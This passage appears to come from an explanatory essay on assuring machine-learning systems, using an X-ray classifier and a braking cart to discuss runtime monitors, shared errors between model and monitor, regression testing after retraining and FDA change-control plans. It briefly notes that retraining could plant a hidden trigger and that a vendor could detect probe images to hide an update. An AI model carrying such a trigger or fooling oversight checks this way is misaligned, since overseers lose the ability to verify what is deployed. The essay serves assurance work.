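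The proof still requires facts about the floor and the rest of the cart. If the floor is wet and the cart brakes at only 1 m/s², the switch should act at 2.41 m. A switch set for 1.31 m could let the cart hit the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s. The distance sensor must be right, so using a second learned system to estimate distance from camera images would bring back the original problem. The network must also be unable to crash the computer that runs the switch. The manufacturer can check all of this, but only while designing the cart, when it chooses the brakes, the sensor and the computer. It then verifies a few simple parts instead of a network it cannot inspect.

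AMLAS, by Hawkins and colleagues, notes that redundancy from components that are not learned may reduce what has to be proved about the learned component, provided the safety requirements specify this.

### Monitors for systems without a simple rule

Simplex works for the cart because a formula separates safe states from dangerous ones. The hospital has a good fallback for its classifier, which is to ask a radiologist to read the X-ray at once. But it has no automatic way to tell when to use that fallback, because nobody has a formula that detects when the classifier is wrong about a collapsed lung.

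What it can have is a runtime monitor that looks for signs of trouble. Conventional software can reject an image from a child or from an unsupported machine. Other monitors use out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike those the developers used. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain where the trouble can lie, using a network that reads traffic signs:

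- The input is outside the conditions for which engineers designed the system, such as a Chinese sign seen by a car made for Europe.
- The input is within those conditions, but the training images contained very few like it, such as a rare European sign.
- The training data covered the sign, but the network failed to learn it.

A monitor that compares inputs with the training data has a fair chance of catching the first two. It is likely to miss the third, because the image closely resembles the training images. The buyer of a closed model also lacks the training data. It can compare new X-rays with its own archive, but this only identifies images that are unusual for the hospital, which may not be the ones that differ from the network's training data.

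Hodge and colleagues also want developers to plan what happens after an alert. Somebody has to take immediate action, judge how serious the alert is and decide how to correct the cause. For the X-ray classifier, the immediate action is easy, because the flagged image just moves to the front of the list. But if the monitor flags one image in five, a hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day would move 20 of them to the front, and the urgent ones would again have to wait.

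### How much a monitor adds

Suppose the classifier makes a dangerous error on one image in 1,000, and a monitor misses one error in 100. If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with the kind of error, the chance that a dangerous error gets past both is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000

At 100 images a day, that is about one every three years.

Now suppose that a tenth of the classifier's errors always escape the monitor, because whatever misled the classifier misleads the monitor too. The monitor still misses only one in 100 of the rest. The chance becomes

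1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

or about 1 in 9,200, which is one every three months. In general, with an error rate *p*, a shared fraction *s* and a miss rate *m* for the other errors, it is

p × [s + (1 − s) × m]

This cannot fall below *p* × *s*, however small *m* becomes. The table gives the chance of an uncaught error for a classifier that fails on one image in 1,000.

| Errors that escape for a shared reason | Monitor misses 1 in 100 of the rest | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest |
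|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |

When a tenth of the errors are shared, making a monitor ten times better at catching the others hardly helps, and reducing the shared errors matters far more.

A monitor that is itself a learned system is likely to share errors with the model it checks. A hospital might buy a second classifier from another company and call a radiologist whenever the two disagree. If both companies trained on the same public collection of X-rays, which contains few images from portable machines, both classifiers may miss the same small lung collapses and agree that the image is clear. To judge this risk in advance, the hospital would need to know what each company trained on, but it added the monitor because it could not inspect how the first classifier was developed.

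Testing can measure the overlap, but it takes as many X-rays as testing the classifier and monitor together. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in 100, the hospital needs about 300 real classifier errors, and the monitor must catch them all. If the classifier makes one error per 1,000 images, collecting them takes about 300,000 X-rays. The hospital would need the same number to show directly that the classifier and monitor together fail on no more than one image in 100,000. It could create errors much more quickly by blurring or cropping images, but a monitor that catches errors on blurred images may not catch the classifier missing a small collapse on a sharp one.

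A monitor reduces the verification work when engineers can verify it by some means other than waiting for errors. They can prove the cart's switch correct and test its brakes in an afternoon. They can read every line of a program that rejects children's X-rays. Littlewood's simple backup for a complex main system works for the same reason. In each case, engineers verify the monitor during development instead of the model, which is less work because the monitor is simpler. If the monitor is another closed network, verifying it is as much work as verifying the model.

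### When an update voids the test

All these arguments assume that the system in use is still the one that was accepted, which is the fifth premise of the argument for substitution. Retraining makes this premise false, because the hospital then has a new classifier, even if it has the same name and average accuracy.

Other updates invalidate fewer of the earlier test results. If the company changes only the colour of the flag on the radiologist's list, and a checksum confirms that the weights are the same, the old figures for the network's accuracy still apply, though the hospital should check that flags still appear. If the update changes how the software resizes images, the network receives different input, so the accuracy figures are in doubt even though the weights are the same. A new threshold changes which patients the software flags but not their scores, so the hospital can recalculate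 its results from the saved scores without running the network again.

Regression testing can recover much of what the hospital loses when the model is retrained. The hospital runs the new version on saved cases and compares the results with the old version's. This takes less work than the first test because radiologists need to look only at the images on which the two versions differ. On the other images, the new version is neither better nor worse than the old one.

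Suppose the hospital runs both versions on 30,000 X-rays from its archive. At a tenth of a second per image, each run takes 50 minutes. If the versions disagree on 60 images, a radiologist who spends a minute on each can determine within an hour which version was right more often, whereas reading all 30,000 would take 500 hours.

The comparison also carries over part of the old claim. Let *q* be the rate at which the new version makes dangerous errors on images that the old one handled safely. Then

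failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + q

If the old version passed 3,000 labelled tests without a dangerous failure, its dangerous failure rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the radiologist, whose review takes an hour, finds no new dangerous error among the 30,000 images, *q* is below one in 10,000, also with 95% confidence. The new version's rate is therefore below 1.1 in 1,000, nearly as low as the hospital's original limit. Confidence in this combined limit is at least 90%, since either of the two limits could be wrong.

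The same comparison would be almost worthless for supporting a claim of one failure in a million, because it cannot rule out a new fault that appears once in 20,000 images. It also covers only the kinds of image in the archive. If the hospital has since bought a new scanner, the comparison does not test the new version on that scanner's images. Retraining could also introduce a hidden trigger that ordinary saved cases are unlikely to activate.

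The hospital should also keep its saved cases private, because the comparison would be of little use if the company had trained the new version on them.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

If every update needed a new marketing submission, companies would rarely update their devices, and patients would be left with faults the companies already knew how to fix. The FDA addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans. It first finalised its guidance on these plans on 4 December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, and issued the current version in August 2025.

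The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a company describe in a plan the changes it intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the original device, and the company can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission and what labelling and quality-system duties apply.

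Under a plan for the X-ray classifier, the company might retrain it once a year on images from more hospitals. It would release the new version only if that version caught at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a test set the developers had never seen, and did no worse than the old version on images from portable machines. The plan would cover extending the classifier to children only if that change were written into it.

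Under this arrangement, the FDA approves the company's procedure for producing and testing new versions, and the company then tests each version. Because the FDA approves the procedure once, later versions can reach patients without the agency first reviewing their test results. The regulator can rely on the company's tests because of evidence about the process, collected before the new versions exist, so the tests do not replace development evidence.

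The hospital still needs to check each new version itself, because the company's test set does not come from the hospital's own patients. A new version could catch 96% of collapses across the company's test hospitals but only 88% at this one. The hospital can ask for a contract that gives it notice of each update, time to run both versions side by side, and the right to return to the old one.

If the classifier runs on the company's computers, the hospital has no file to check and may not know when the classifier has been updated. The hospital can send the same 50 saved X-rays every night and compare the scores. Retraining changes millions of weights, so at least some of the scores will almost certainly change, if only in the third decimal place. This is an easy way to catch an update that somebody forgot to announce, but unchanged scores do not rule out an update, because a company that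 wanted to hide one could recognise the 50 images and return the old answers.
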